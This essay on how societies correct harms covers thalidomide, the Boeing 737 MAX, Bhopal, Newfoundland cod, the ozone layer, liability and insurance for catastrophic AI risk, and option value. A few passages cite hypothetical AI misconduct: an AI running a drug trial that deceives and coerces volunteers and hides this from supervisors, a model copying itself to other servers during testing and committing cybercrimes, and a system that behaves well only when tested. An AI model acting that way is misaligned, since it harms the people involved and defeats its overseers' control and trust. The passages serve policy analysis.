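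The first child affected by thalidomide was born on 25 December 1956, before the drug went on sale. The father worked for Grünenthal and had brought samples home for his wife, but nobody connected the child's condition to the drug. The typical deformity, in which hands or feet grow almost directly from the body, was extremely rare. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, a Munich gynaecologist who saw a case in 1959 could find no other in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913. In September 1960, two doctors told a medical meeting about two such babies, born on consecutive days in the same small town. By August 1961, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz estimated that defects of this kind had become ten times as common in his city, Hamburg.

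A sudden rise in a very rare condition is much easier to notice than extra cases of a common one, such as lung cancer. Even so, doctors took over a year to trace the birth deformities to thalidomide. One of them, Weicker, noticed in August 1961 that five of his 20 case histories mentioned the drug. He dropped the idea because somebody had wrongly told him that Americans used it widely and had no such births. Some mothers had unknowingly taken thalidomide in mixed preparations that did not name it. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar deformities within five weeks, checked the mothers' notes and found that thalidomide was the only drug they had in common. His hospital stopped using it within days, but his warning took another five months to reach the British distributor's head office.

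Lenz first suspected thalidomide on 11 November 1961 and telephoned Grünenthal on 16 November. The company withdrew the drug ten days later. In a lecture reproduced in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, he credited the withdrawal mostly to press reports. Sales continued for several months in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan.

The correction came 15 days after Lenz's first suspicion, 14 months after the first recognisable sign and almost five years after the first victim. Most of the delay was spent finding the cause, whereas most of the delay with tobacco came after scientists had agreed on it.

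Grünenthal did resist, and it had already ignored a lesser injury that could have served as a warning shot. From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told the company that patients had tingling and abnormally cold hands and feet. When a neurologist suggested possible nerve damage that October, the company replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". By the end of May 1961, doctors had counted at least 1,300 cases, and Grünenthal took steps to make the drug prescription-only.

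Reports of nerve damage led to a prescription rule in Germany, but in the United States they helped keep thalidomide off the market, mainly because Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing it at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), could act before it went on sale. She already thought the safety data too weak, and the reports added to her doubts. She refused to approve the drug. However, the American licensee had given it to doctors for trials, and about 20,000 patients took it, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Officials linked birth defects in 17 American children to the drug.

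The American law of 1962 was partly the result of good timing. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, but mostly about drug prices and misleading advertisements. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he reintroduced his bill after the news from Europe, with safety provisions drafted by the agency. Writing a bill from scratch might have taken much longer. Both houses of Congress passed it unanimously. Until then, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The new law required explicit approval and proof that the drug worked. Some people now propose this system as a model for AI.

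Redress came slowly. A German criminal trial ended in 1970 without a verdict. Vargesson notes that nobody has successfully prosecuted Grünenthal, that the company first apologised in 2012, and that support for survivors still varies by country.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because the single sensor it relied on wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

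The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, then estimated the remaining risk. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the FAA's analysis, dated 3 December 2018. The agency expected that, if the software wasn't fixed, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, or about one every two years. It let the plane keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019. Boeing told a pilots' union that the fix might take about six weeks.

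The FAA's estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, a delay that could have destroyed a real aircraft. Boeing knew this but apparently never told the FAA. The estimate was for a future fleet of 4,800 planes. The actual fleet was less than a tenth of that size, so if the estimate had been right, a second crash within five months would have been very unlikely.

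The second crash came on 10 March 2019, in Ethiopia, and killed 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

Regulators could move this fast because they already had the power to ground an aircraft without first proving a case in court. It also helped that airlines had other planes to fly and that regulators abroad did not have to wait for the FAA, which had certified the plane. Until the second crash, though, Boeing and the FAA could still treat the first as something pilots should have handled. The FAA's head told a congressional hearing that the agency had not known the root cause after the first crash, but he later acknowledged in writing that it had known about the faulty sensor and how MCAS reacted to it.

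Something similar had happened with the DC-10 in the 1970s. In 1972, one lost a cargo door in flight over Ontario and landed safely. The FAA accepted the manufacturer's informal promise to fix the doors and did not issue a binding order. Two years later, another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people. Even in aviation, which has some of the best accident investigators of any industry, a fault is sometimes corrected only after a second failure.

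The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. By then Boeing had reported its first annual loss since 1997, and Fortune (2020) reported that the company expected total costs of more than $18 billion. In FlightGlobal's breakdown, $8.3 billion of this was compensation for customers, and the rest came from disrupted and more expensive production. Legal penalties were much smaller, with Boeing (2021) recording a $744 million charge for a settlement with the Justice Department, about 4% of the other costs. Airlines know exactly what they have lost when an aircraft is unsafe and can buy from a competitor, which gives them far more power over a manufacturer than smokers had over cigarette companies.

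The criminal case was still in court seven years after the planes stopped flying. In May 2025, the US Department of Justice agreed to drop the fraud charge if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and took remedial steps. The judge allowed this in November because he thought he had no power to refuse, although The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026) quotes him saying the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The Fifth Circuit (2026) rejected the families' challenge in March 2026. Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the court declined to rehear the case in May.

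### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. The reaction released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the neighbourhoods around the plant. Thousands of people died within days, and the cause was clear without epidemiological studies. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide.

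The leak ended because the tank had emptied, not because anyone stopped it. There was far too little warning that night for anybody to act on, and the size of the tank limited the number of deaths more than any human response did. Two weeks later, engineers processed the chemical left in the other tanks. The plant never returned to normal production.

The window for action was longer, about three years, if one counts earlier signs. A gas leak killed a worker at the plant in 1981. From 1982 a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, warned in print that the plant could destroy the city, but the authorities let the plant keep running.

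American legislators responded to Bhopal fairly quickly, partly because a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had a smaller leak in 1985. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring companies to disclose the dangerous chemicals they stored and communities to plan for emergencies. As with thalidomide, a disaster in one country led to stricter safety rules in another that had suffered much less.

Bhopal's victims fared badly. In 1985, India's parliament gave the government the sole right to sue on their behalf. The government sued in New York, but a judge sent the case back to India in 1986. It had asked for more than $3 billion, but in February 1989 it settled for $470 million without consulting the victims. Union Carbide's share price rose on the news.

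India's Supreme Court approved that sum assuming the gas had killed about 3,000 people. Officials eventually recognised more than 5,000 deaths and more than half a million injuries, and many campaigners think the death toll was several times higher. Most of the injured received 25,000 rupees, then worth less than $1,000, and the same again after 2004. The settlement did not cover people who later drank groundwater contaminated by waste from the plant, and hundreds of tonnes of toxic waste stayed on the site until 2025. The government asked the court in 2010 to increase the compensation, and the court refused in 2023.

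The victims did not get adequate redress, even though the cause was obvious and the defendant was solvent. This was partly because a sudden event had caused chronic harm. The leak lasted a few hours, but damage to lungs and eyes developed over years, and the settlement set the compensation before anyone knew how much damage there was. The victims were also poor and had no control over their own case.

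### What helped, and when it would not

Comparing these cases with the chronic harms suggests that a clear link between a harm and its cause speeds correction. Suddenness makes that link easier to see. An aircraft that crashes minutes after take-off has few possible causes, and investigators can recover its flight recorders, whereas a lung cancer that appears after forty years has many possible causes. Even a spectacular failure may not lead to quick correction when the link is in doubt, as it was after the first MAX crash.

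But each of the three disasters could do only limited harm. Thalidomide could harm only children whose mothers took it early in pregnancy, there were only 387 MAX aircraft by March 2019, and the Bhopal tank held a fixed amount of gas. The people who had to respond were mostly out of danger, so newspapers, hospitals, regulators and legislatures kept working normally. If a failure disabled those institutions, there might be no one able to correct it, even if it were just as visible and its cause just as obvious.

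Failures that do limited harm also allow a second chance. Aviation regulators could still learn what they had missed after the first crash when a second killed another 157 people, a terrible but limited loss. AI developers will get such a chance only if early failures are small and somebody recognises them for what they are.

### The Newfoundland cod

The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador is an example of a harm that built up slowly but still faster than people corrected it. Foreign trawlers drove the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock shrank. Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977, and its scientists expected the cod to recover.

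The scientists overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s. One reason was that they relied partly on the commercial trawlers' catch per hour of effort. The trawlers had improving equipment and went where the remaining fish gathered, so their catches held up while the population fell. By the middle of the decade, fishermen who worked close to shore in small boats were complaining that something was wrong. When the scientists corrected their estimates in 1989 and advised a deep cut in the catch, the government made a much smaller one because thousands of jobs depended on the fishery.

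Canada stopped commercial fishing for northern cod in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The government expected the moratorium to last two years, but it lasted until 2024, when the fishery reopened with an annual limit of 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch. Scientists still disagree about why the recovery took so long. Cold water, seals and a shortage of the small fish that cod eat may all have slowed it.

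The correction lag was only six or seven years, counting from the inshore fishermen's complaints, compared with decades for tobacco and asbestos, but that was still too long to prevent the collapse. Better technology had hidden the usual sign of trouble, a falling catch, so the people in charge saw it late, and political concern about jobs then delayed action further. The decline was not abrupt enough to force a decision before the stock had collapsed.

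The cod have partly recovered, so "irreversible" needs qualifying here. But a fisherman who lost his livelihood at forty in 1992 was over seventy when the fishery reopened.

### The ozone layer

Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before most of the possible damage had happened. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted from chemistry that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone, but nobody had yet measured a serious loss. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the pressure to do more then weakened for several years.

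In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Models of the time had predicted nothing like it. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole, and the decisive aircraft measurements were still under way. The treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, and within five years governments had agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

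A team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman later simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In that simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The United Nations' 2022 assessment projected that the real ozone layer would return to its 1980 level over most of the globe by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

The ozone hole was a shock, and governments might well have moved more slowly if they had only had a theory to act on. They were also lucky that the hole appeared while the worst damage was still decades away. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, so waiting for an obvious rise in skin cancer would have meant decades of further damage. Because of the theory, scientists already suspected CFCs when the hole appeared. When thalidomide began causing birth defects, nobody had a suspected cause, and doctors needed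 more than a year to find one.

The Montreal Protocol prevented most of the harm from CFCs, though the European Environment Agency points out that it came too late to prevent all of it. Newfoundland's cod also declined gradually, so the producers' incentives probably explain the different outcomes. CFC makers could sell substitutes, while the fishing towns had nothing to replace the cod.

### The failures missing from the record

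Every disaster described so far left people who could investigate it and write about it. If a failure had killed or permanently disempowered everyone, no historian would have been left to record it. The record of human disasters therefore contains only failures that humanity survived, whatever the true odds of surviving one, which seriously limits what history can reveal about catastrophes.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe has a probability P of happening in some period, and that humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Survivors looking back will find such a catastrophe in their past with probability

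PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and everyone always survives, this comes to 50%, and the record is accurate. If the chance of survival is only 10%, it comes to about 9%. Survivors who judged the risk from their own history would think the catastrophe much rarer than it was.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that this does not distort estimates of risk. Surviving a dangerous period is, after all, some evidence that it was not so dangerous. The dispute matters more for old hazards such as asteroids than for new ones. Humanity has survived asteroids for a very long time but has no comparable experience of highly capable AI systems. Whoever is right, we can't tell from a record of only survivable failures how often a new kind of failure would be survivable.

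Outsiders can study a smaller failure even if it destroys everyone involved, although the evidence may be poor. Norse farmers lived in Greenland for more than 400 years. The last written record of them describes a wedding in 1408, and archaeologists still disagree about whether they died out or left.

Successful prevention is also hard to see. Kelsey is famous because thalidomide harmed thousands of children in other countries, which showed what she had prevented. If every regulator had refused the drug, her decision would probably look like routine bureaucratic delay. This bias makes societies look worse at dealing with danger than they are, which is the opposite of the anthropic shadow's effect. There is no good way to tell how far the two biases offset each other.

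Near misses offer some evidence about the missing cases, but they are hard to interpret. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. This could mean that human judgement was an effective safeguard, or that a great deal depended on who was working that night.

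## Why lawsuits deter less as the possible harm grows

The prospect of a lawsuit deters firms least when the possible harm is largest. Lawsuits over tobacco, asbestos and opioids came after the harm had begun, but a firm that expects to pay for injuries also has a reason to avoid causing them. If this deterrent worked for misaligned AI, it would matter less whether a court could act in time after a disaster.

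### How liability prevents harm

Much of the economic theory of liability comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. In his basic model, a firm spends an amount x on precautions, which lower p(x), the probability of an accident that would do harm h. The expected cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its expected cost is then the same as society's, so it takes the right amount of care even if no court knows which precautions are right.

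The more common rule is negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that this rule can also lead firms to take the right precautions, provided courts know what those are. But a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it has too little reason to cut back on a dangerous activity or to research safety measures that no court would yet expect. This gap is serious for AI because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

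### When liability does worse than regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety rules. He argued that the choice between them depends on whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, whether firms or regulators know more about the danger, and what each system costs to run. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had already put the limits on payment and on lawsuits into the firm's calculation. A firm facing only the threat of a lawsuit minimises

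x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the probability that someone sues over the harm, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If q is less than 1, or the assets are less than the harm, the firm spends too little on safety.

Slow harm mainly reduces q. Smokers sued for decades without keeping any winnings, and leaded petrol prompted no important suits. A Cato Institute article on the Johns-Manville bankruptcy noted that asbestos victims usually had to show which of many suppliers had sold the asbestos that injured them. The delay before harm appears weakens the threat further. At 5% interest, a dollar of damages due in forty years costs a firm only 14 cents today, and the managers who made the decision will probably have retired by then.

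Courts can partly make up for victims who don't successfully sue by awarding larger damages to those who do. If only one victim in ten succeeds, Shavell's rule is to multiply the damages by ten, so that the firm expects to pay an amount equal to the total harm. This works only if the firm can pay the larger sum.

Sudden harm often makes it easier to identify a defendant, as with Boeing, but the damages can be more than any defendant could pay. A party that can't pay in full is "judgment-proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) pointed out that this can happen to companies as well as individuals. Some AI firms are already judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) gives the example of AI legal advice, which often comes from young companies with little money. No single company could pay for a disaster comparable to Covid-19, which cost the United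 States $16 trillion according to an estimate cited by Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

Whether firms or regulators know more about the risks is harder to settle. Lawsuits have an advantage over regulation when a firm understands its own risks better than a regulator does, because the firm can choose precautions to suit them. Tobacco and asbestos companies knew a lot about their risks, but that didn't help anyone while they expected to escape paying damages. When harm is slow, a regulator may also use health statistics to find a danger that no single firm can see.

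Developers know their own AI systems best, but the risk of a sudden catastrophe that has never happened is hard for anyone to estimate. Competition may also favour developers who estimate it badly. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), the AI insurance researcher Cristian Trout suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the risks. In Shavell's model, a firm that underestimates a risk takes even less care, and a regulator with better information can correct the mistake.

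Shavell concluded that using liability and regulation together is often best. A regulator who can't tell firms apart must set one standard for all, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than it requires. But if the probability of being sued (q) or the firm's assets (y) are low enough, liability adds nothing, because the threat is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard.

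### A worked example

Suppose an AI company with $500 billion in assets is about to release a system that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. A $10 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%, reducing society's expected loss by $50 billion, five times what the precaution costs. But the company can't lose more than its $500 billion, so the precaution would reduce its expected damages by only $2.5 billion. If the company cares only about money, it will turn the precaution down.

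The table shows the value of the same precaution for disasters of different sizes. All rows except the last are for cases where victims always sue and win.

| Possible loss | Expected saving for society | Expected saving for the company | Company's share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 100% |
| $2 trillion | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | 25% |
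| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | 5% |
| $10 trillion, with no court or plaintiff left | $50 billion | $0 | 0% |

Once the possible loss passes $500 billion, any further increase costs the company nothing. Society should want the precaution if the loss could exceed $2 trillion, but the company would still decline it even if the loss could be a thousand times that amount.

The $500 billion figure may overstate what a court could collect. If it is a stock-market value, much of it reflects expected future profits, which could vanish in the disaster before a court collected anything. The company's managers might still pay for the precaution because they fear for themselves. Carlsmith acknowledged this restraint, but it doesn't come from the law.

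A small effect also makes judgment-proof firms more careful. A company can't lose money in court that it has already spent on safety, so safety is slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. In the example, this is worth 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, which is far too little to change the decision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that the effect matters less the more unlikely the disaster is, and cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms took less care when they couldn't pay for the harm.

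### Weil's proposal: make companies pay for near misses

A court can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible or destroys the legal system. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that if the same AI system causes a smaller harm first, the court could make the company pay for having risked such a catastrophe. The court would do this through punitive damages, which can be awarded on top of compensation.

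Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system running a drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each and $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

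Weil also proposes making AI developers strictly liable and requiring them to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase. He was due to present all three measures in a talk in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Companies might learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. That could be worse than doing nothing, because it would remove the warnings. Weil discusses this problem under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper. He proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. In the drug trial, better checks for deception might have reduced both risks, whereas limiting the number of volunteers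 would have reduced injuries without making the system less deceptive.

The proposal also depends on how often a dangerous system has a small, visible failure before any disaster. Suppose only one in ten systems as dangerous as the one in the drug trial does. A developer would then expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. Under Shavell's rule for injurers who often escape liability, the award should rise to $20 billion. At one in a hundred, it should be $200 billion, and at one in a thousand, $2 trillion, which is four times the assets of the company in the worked example. Near-miss damages can therefore deter larger disasters than ordinary damages can, but they too are limited by what a company can pay.

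Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if developers and their insurers expect such warning shots to be rare, though he sees no strong reason to think they will be. The AI incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on how rare they are.

### Trout's objections

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) makes four objections to Weil's proposed punitive damages. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and may violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. Smaller harms that reliably indicate a risk of catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the link between such harms and catastrophe case by case, without using all the available information. Finally, companies would learn so little from the awards about which precautions to take that they might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety.

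The legal obstacles are large. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation. He argues that courts have the power to change the rules on malice and recklessness, but he would prefer legislation, partly because developers could learn from a statute what to expect before the first case. Such fair warning is part of what due process protects, but a legislature can't override the Constitution. If AI capabilities rose very quickly, there would also be no time to establish the rule through lawsuits.

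Weil's article replied to three other scholars, but it also bears on Trout's worry about estimates. He points out that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of its size. A regulator must make that estimate in advance, whereas a jury makes it after seeing how a particular system failed.

This is a good answer to the objection that juries would guess, but a weaker one to the objection that companies wouldn't know how to respond. A developer deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a precaution needs to predict how much a future jury would reduce the damages because of that precaution, and even experts might disagree widely about that.

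Others doubt that more liability is desirable. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth to them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shielding developers who submit to private safety certification from some lawsuits over their users' misconduct.

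### The nuclear precedent

For catastrophes that insurers could still cover, Trout recommends copying the American nuclear industry's insurance system. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and caps their liability for an accident. If the damage exceeds one operator's policy, all the others must contribute. The policy and the contributions together now provide about $16 billion.

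Trout would make developers of the most advanced AI models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, meaning victims could claim only from the developer, which would reduce litigation and make the risk easier to insure. Liability would be capped because premiums might otherwise be unaffordable.

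Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay in damages, so a legal cap need not favor the industry. Trout proposes setting the cap well above what a developer could pay and requiring it to insure the whole amount. He suggests that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably not produce more care. For the company in the worked example, however, a $200 billion cap would weaken deterrence, cutting its saving from the precaution from $2.5 billion to $1 billion. The cap would have to exceed $500 billion to strengthen deterrence, and it is far from clear that insurers could provide that much coverage.

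Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to run nuclear plants safely, so the state can reasonably limit liability and rely on safety rules. Since nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, he wants developers to bear the full risk themselves or through private insurance.

The shared layer of nuclear insurance may be easier to adapt. Oxford Law Blogs describes a proposal to make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible company can't pay. If five companies each had $500 billion, they could together lose $2.5 trillion, so the $10 billion precaution would save the group $12.5 billion in expected damages. The company with the dangerous system would still save only $2.5 billion, but the other four would have good reason to press it to take the precaution or to help pay for it. However, sharing liability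 doesn't help with much larger disasters, or with any disaster that leaves no court to divide the damages.

The nuclear scheme has a fairly good record, but no American accident has tested its limits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million. The accident also served as a warning. In response, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety advice and is part of the system Trout admires. He reports that when one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board, and the chief executive lost his job.

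### Can insurers make AI companies safer?

Insurance can also make firms less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, since they can charge careless firms more. When insurers can't observe this, compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to be careful.

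In a 2025 article, Trout considers when the benefit of insurance outweighs the moral hazard. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that researches safer technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Other insurers have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. He concludes that insurers have most to offer where a rare catastrophe would harm people other than the firm's customers. Customers can punish a seller directly, as airlines did Boeing, but outsiders have less power over it. One of his examples is an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

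Trout doesn't expect the market to provide suitable cover on its own. Insurers are already introducing liability policies for AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026), but policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout wants a law requiring a few major developers to insure against these risks, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut and could keep the benefits of its safety research. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject, though he says it did not fund the research.

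His argument is plausible for accidents that inspectors can foresee. It is weaker for a misaligned system that behaves well whenever it is tested, because the insurer may be no better than the developer at judging the danger. Premiums also reflect only what the insurer might have to pay. If the insurer covers $500 billion, the $10 billion precaution reduces its expected payout by $2.5 billion, the same amount the uninsured company would save. Insurance still helps by charging an overconfident developer now rather than after a disaster it doesn't expect. But it can't make the developer take account of losses above the policy limit.

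### Payment before the harm

For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. Developers who use more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. If the estimate is right, the company in the worked example owes $100 billion without the precaution and $50 billion with it. Spending $10 billion on the precaution therefore cuts the company's fee by $50 billion, which equals the precaution's value to society. The incentive works even if the disaster would leave no court or plaintiff, because the company pays before any disaster happens.

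As Trout notes, governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, so in the worst case this insurance could never pay out. The fee would then be only a tax on dangerous activity. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, supports such taxes where injurers might escape lawsuits, but would otherwise rely on liability, which doesn't require the state to estimate the expected harm in advance.

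That calculation is the weak point of the scheme. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will answer. Experts are paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy as long as most others are honest. Because developers have a conflict of interest, the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee.

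Even honest experts can underestimate the risk. If they put it at 0.1% rather than 1%, and the precaution still halves it, the saving on the fee falls to $5 billion and the company again declines to take the precaution. The fee's design also matters. Trout criticises the nuclear industry's indemnity fees because they depended on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reward for running it more safely. But he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which could have much the same fault unless the fee also reflected each developer's precautions.

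Liability can therefore deter developers from risking a sudden catastrophe only if a lesser failure comes first and leaves somebody able to sue, or if the law makes developers pay in advance. Requiring payment in advance is close to regulation. Weil's insurance requirement would bar a developer from deploying its system if it had neither affordable insurance nor enough capital of its own. The insurer would have much the same power that Frances Kelsey had over thalidomide, but unlike her, it would lose money if it approved something dangerous and someone survived to make a claim.

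## When to act before the harm: irreversibility and the cost of waiting

A fee, an insurance requirement or an approval process takes effect before anyone has been hurt, so some of the products it delays will turn out to be safe. In the 1970s, economists worked out when acting early is justified despite such mistakes. They were thinking about forests and motorways, but the reasoning applies to any product that might do lasting damage.

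### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the choice between preserving land and developing it. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, the future benefits are uncertain and the destruction is irreversible.

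Analysts often chose between reversible and irreversible options by replacing each uncertain benefit with its average and picking the option with the higher total. This method leads people to make irreversible choices too often. A government deciding whether to fell a forest to build a road may know more about the forest's worth next year, but it can use that knowledge only if the forest is still standing. Economists call the extra value of a choice that can still be changed its quasi-option value, or option value.

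Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version of the mathematics. If a and b are the later payoffs from developing and from preserving, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, then

option value = E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

The first term is the average payoff to someone who learns the truth and then takes the better option, and the second is the payoff to someone who has to choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns the truth can always ignore it and make the choice they would have made without it. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average payoff. Fisher also shows that the result is equivalent to one about business investment, in which a firm that builds a factory today gives up the option of building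 it later, when prices are clearer.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delaying a decision gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved, so the case for waiting depends on new information arriving.

### A two-period example

Suppose a product brings society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it also causes damage of 60 per period. The numbers are invented, and the interest rate is zero.

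Launching now is worth 10 − (10% × 60) = 4 in the first period. Everyone then learns whether the product is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and brings another 10, which adds 9 to the expected value. If it is dangerous, the company withdraws it. The table gives the totals under different assumptions about what withdrawal achieves and whether people learn anything by waiting.

| | Launch now | Wait one period | Better choice |
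|---|---|---|---|
| The truth comes out anyway, and withdrawal stops the damage | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0 + 9 = 9 | Launch |
| The truth comes out anyway, but the damage continues after withdrawal | 4 + 9 − 6 = 7 | 0 + 9 = 9 | Wait |
| Only use reveals the danger, and withdrawal stops the damage | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Launch |
| Only use reveals the danger, and the damage continues after withdrawal | 4 + 9 − 6 = 7 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Launch |

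When withdrawal stops the damage, launching is better even though the product may be dangerous. Waiting would give up the 4 from the first period and gain nothing, because the company can correct its mistake. When the damage continues, there is a 10% chance of suffering another 60 in the second period, an expected loss of 6. Waiting avoids that loss at a cost of 4, so it comes out ahead by 2. (If the damage was coming anyway, the company might as well keep selling the product, but that would raise the value of launching only to 8.)

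The second-period launch is worth 10 − 6 = 4 if the decision must be made today and 9 if it can be made after learning the truth, so the option value is 5. An analyst who forgot that information was coming would compare 7 for launching with 4 for waiting, and would wrongly launch. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat the option value as a correction for this mistake, which here works like a tax of 5 on launching. An analyst who has already allowed for the coming information shouldn't apply the correction as well.

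Irreversibility doesn't always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible action can still be worth taking. In the first row, where withdrawal stops the damage, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above one in six. In the second row, where withdrawal doesn't stop it, the threshold is one in twelve, so irreversibility halves the risk worth accepting.

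People also disagree about which row describes AI. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that an uncertain chance of irreversibility can change the best initial policy. In the example, if the truth comes out anyway, waiting is better once the chance that the damage would continue exceeds two in three. That threshold falls as the damage gets larger. If the dangerous product caused damage of 80 per period instead of 60, launching would be worth 11 with stoppable damage and 3 with continuing damage, and waiting would be better once the chance of continuing damage exceeded one in four.

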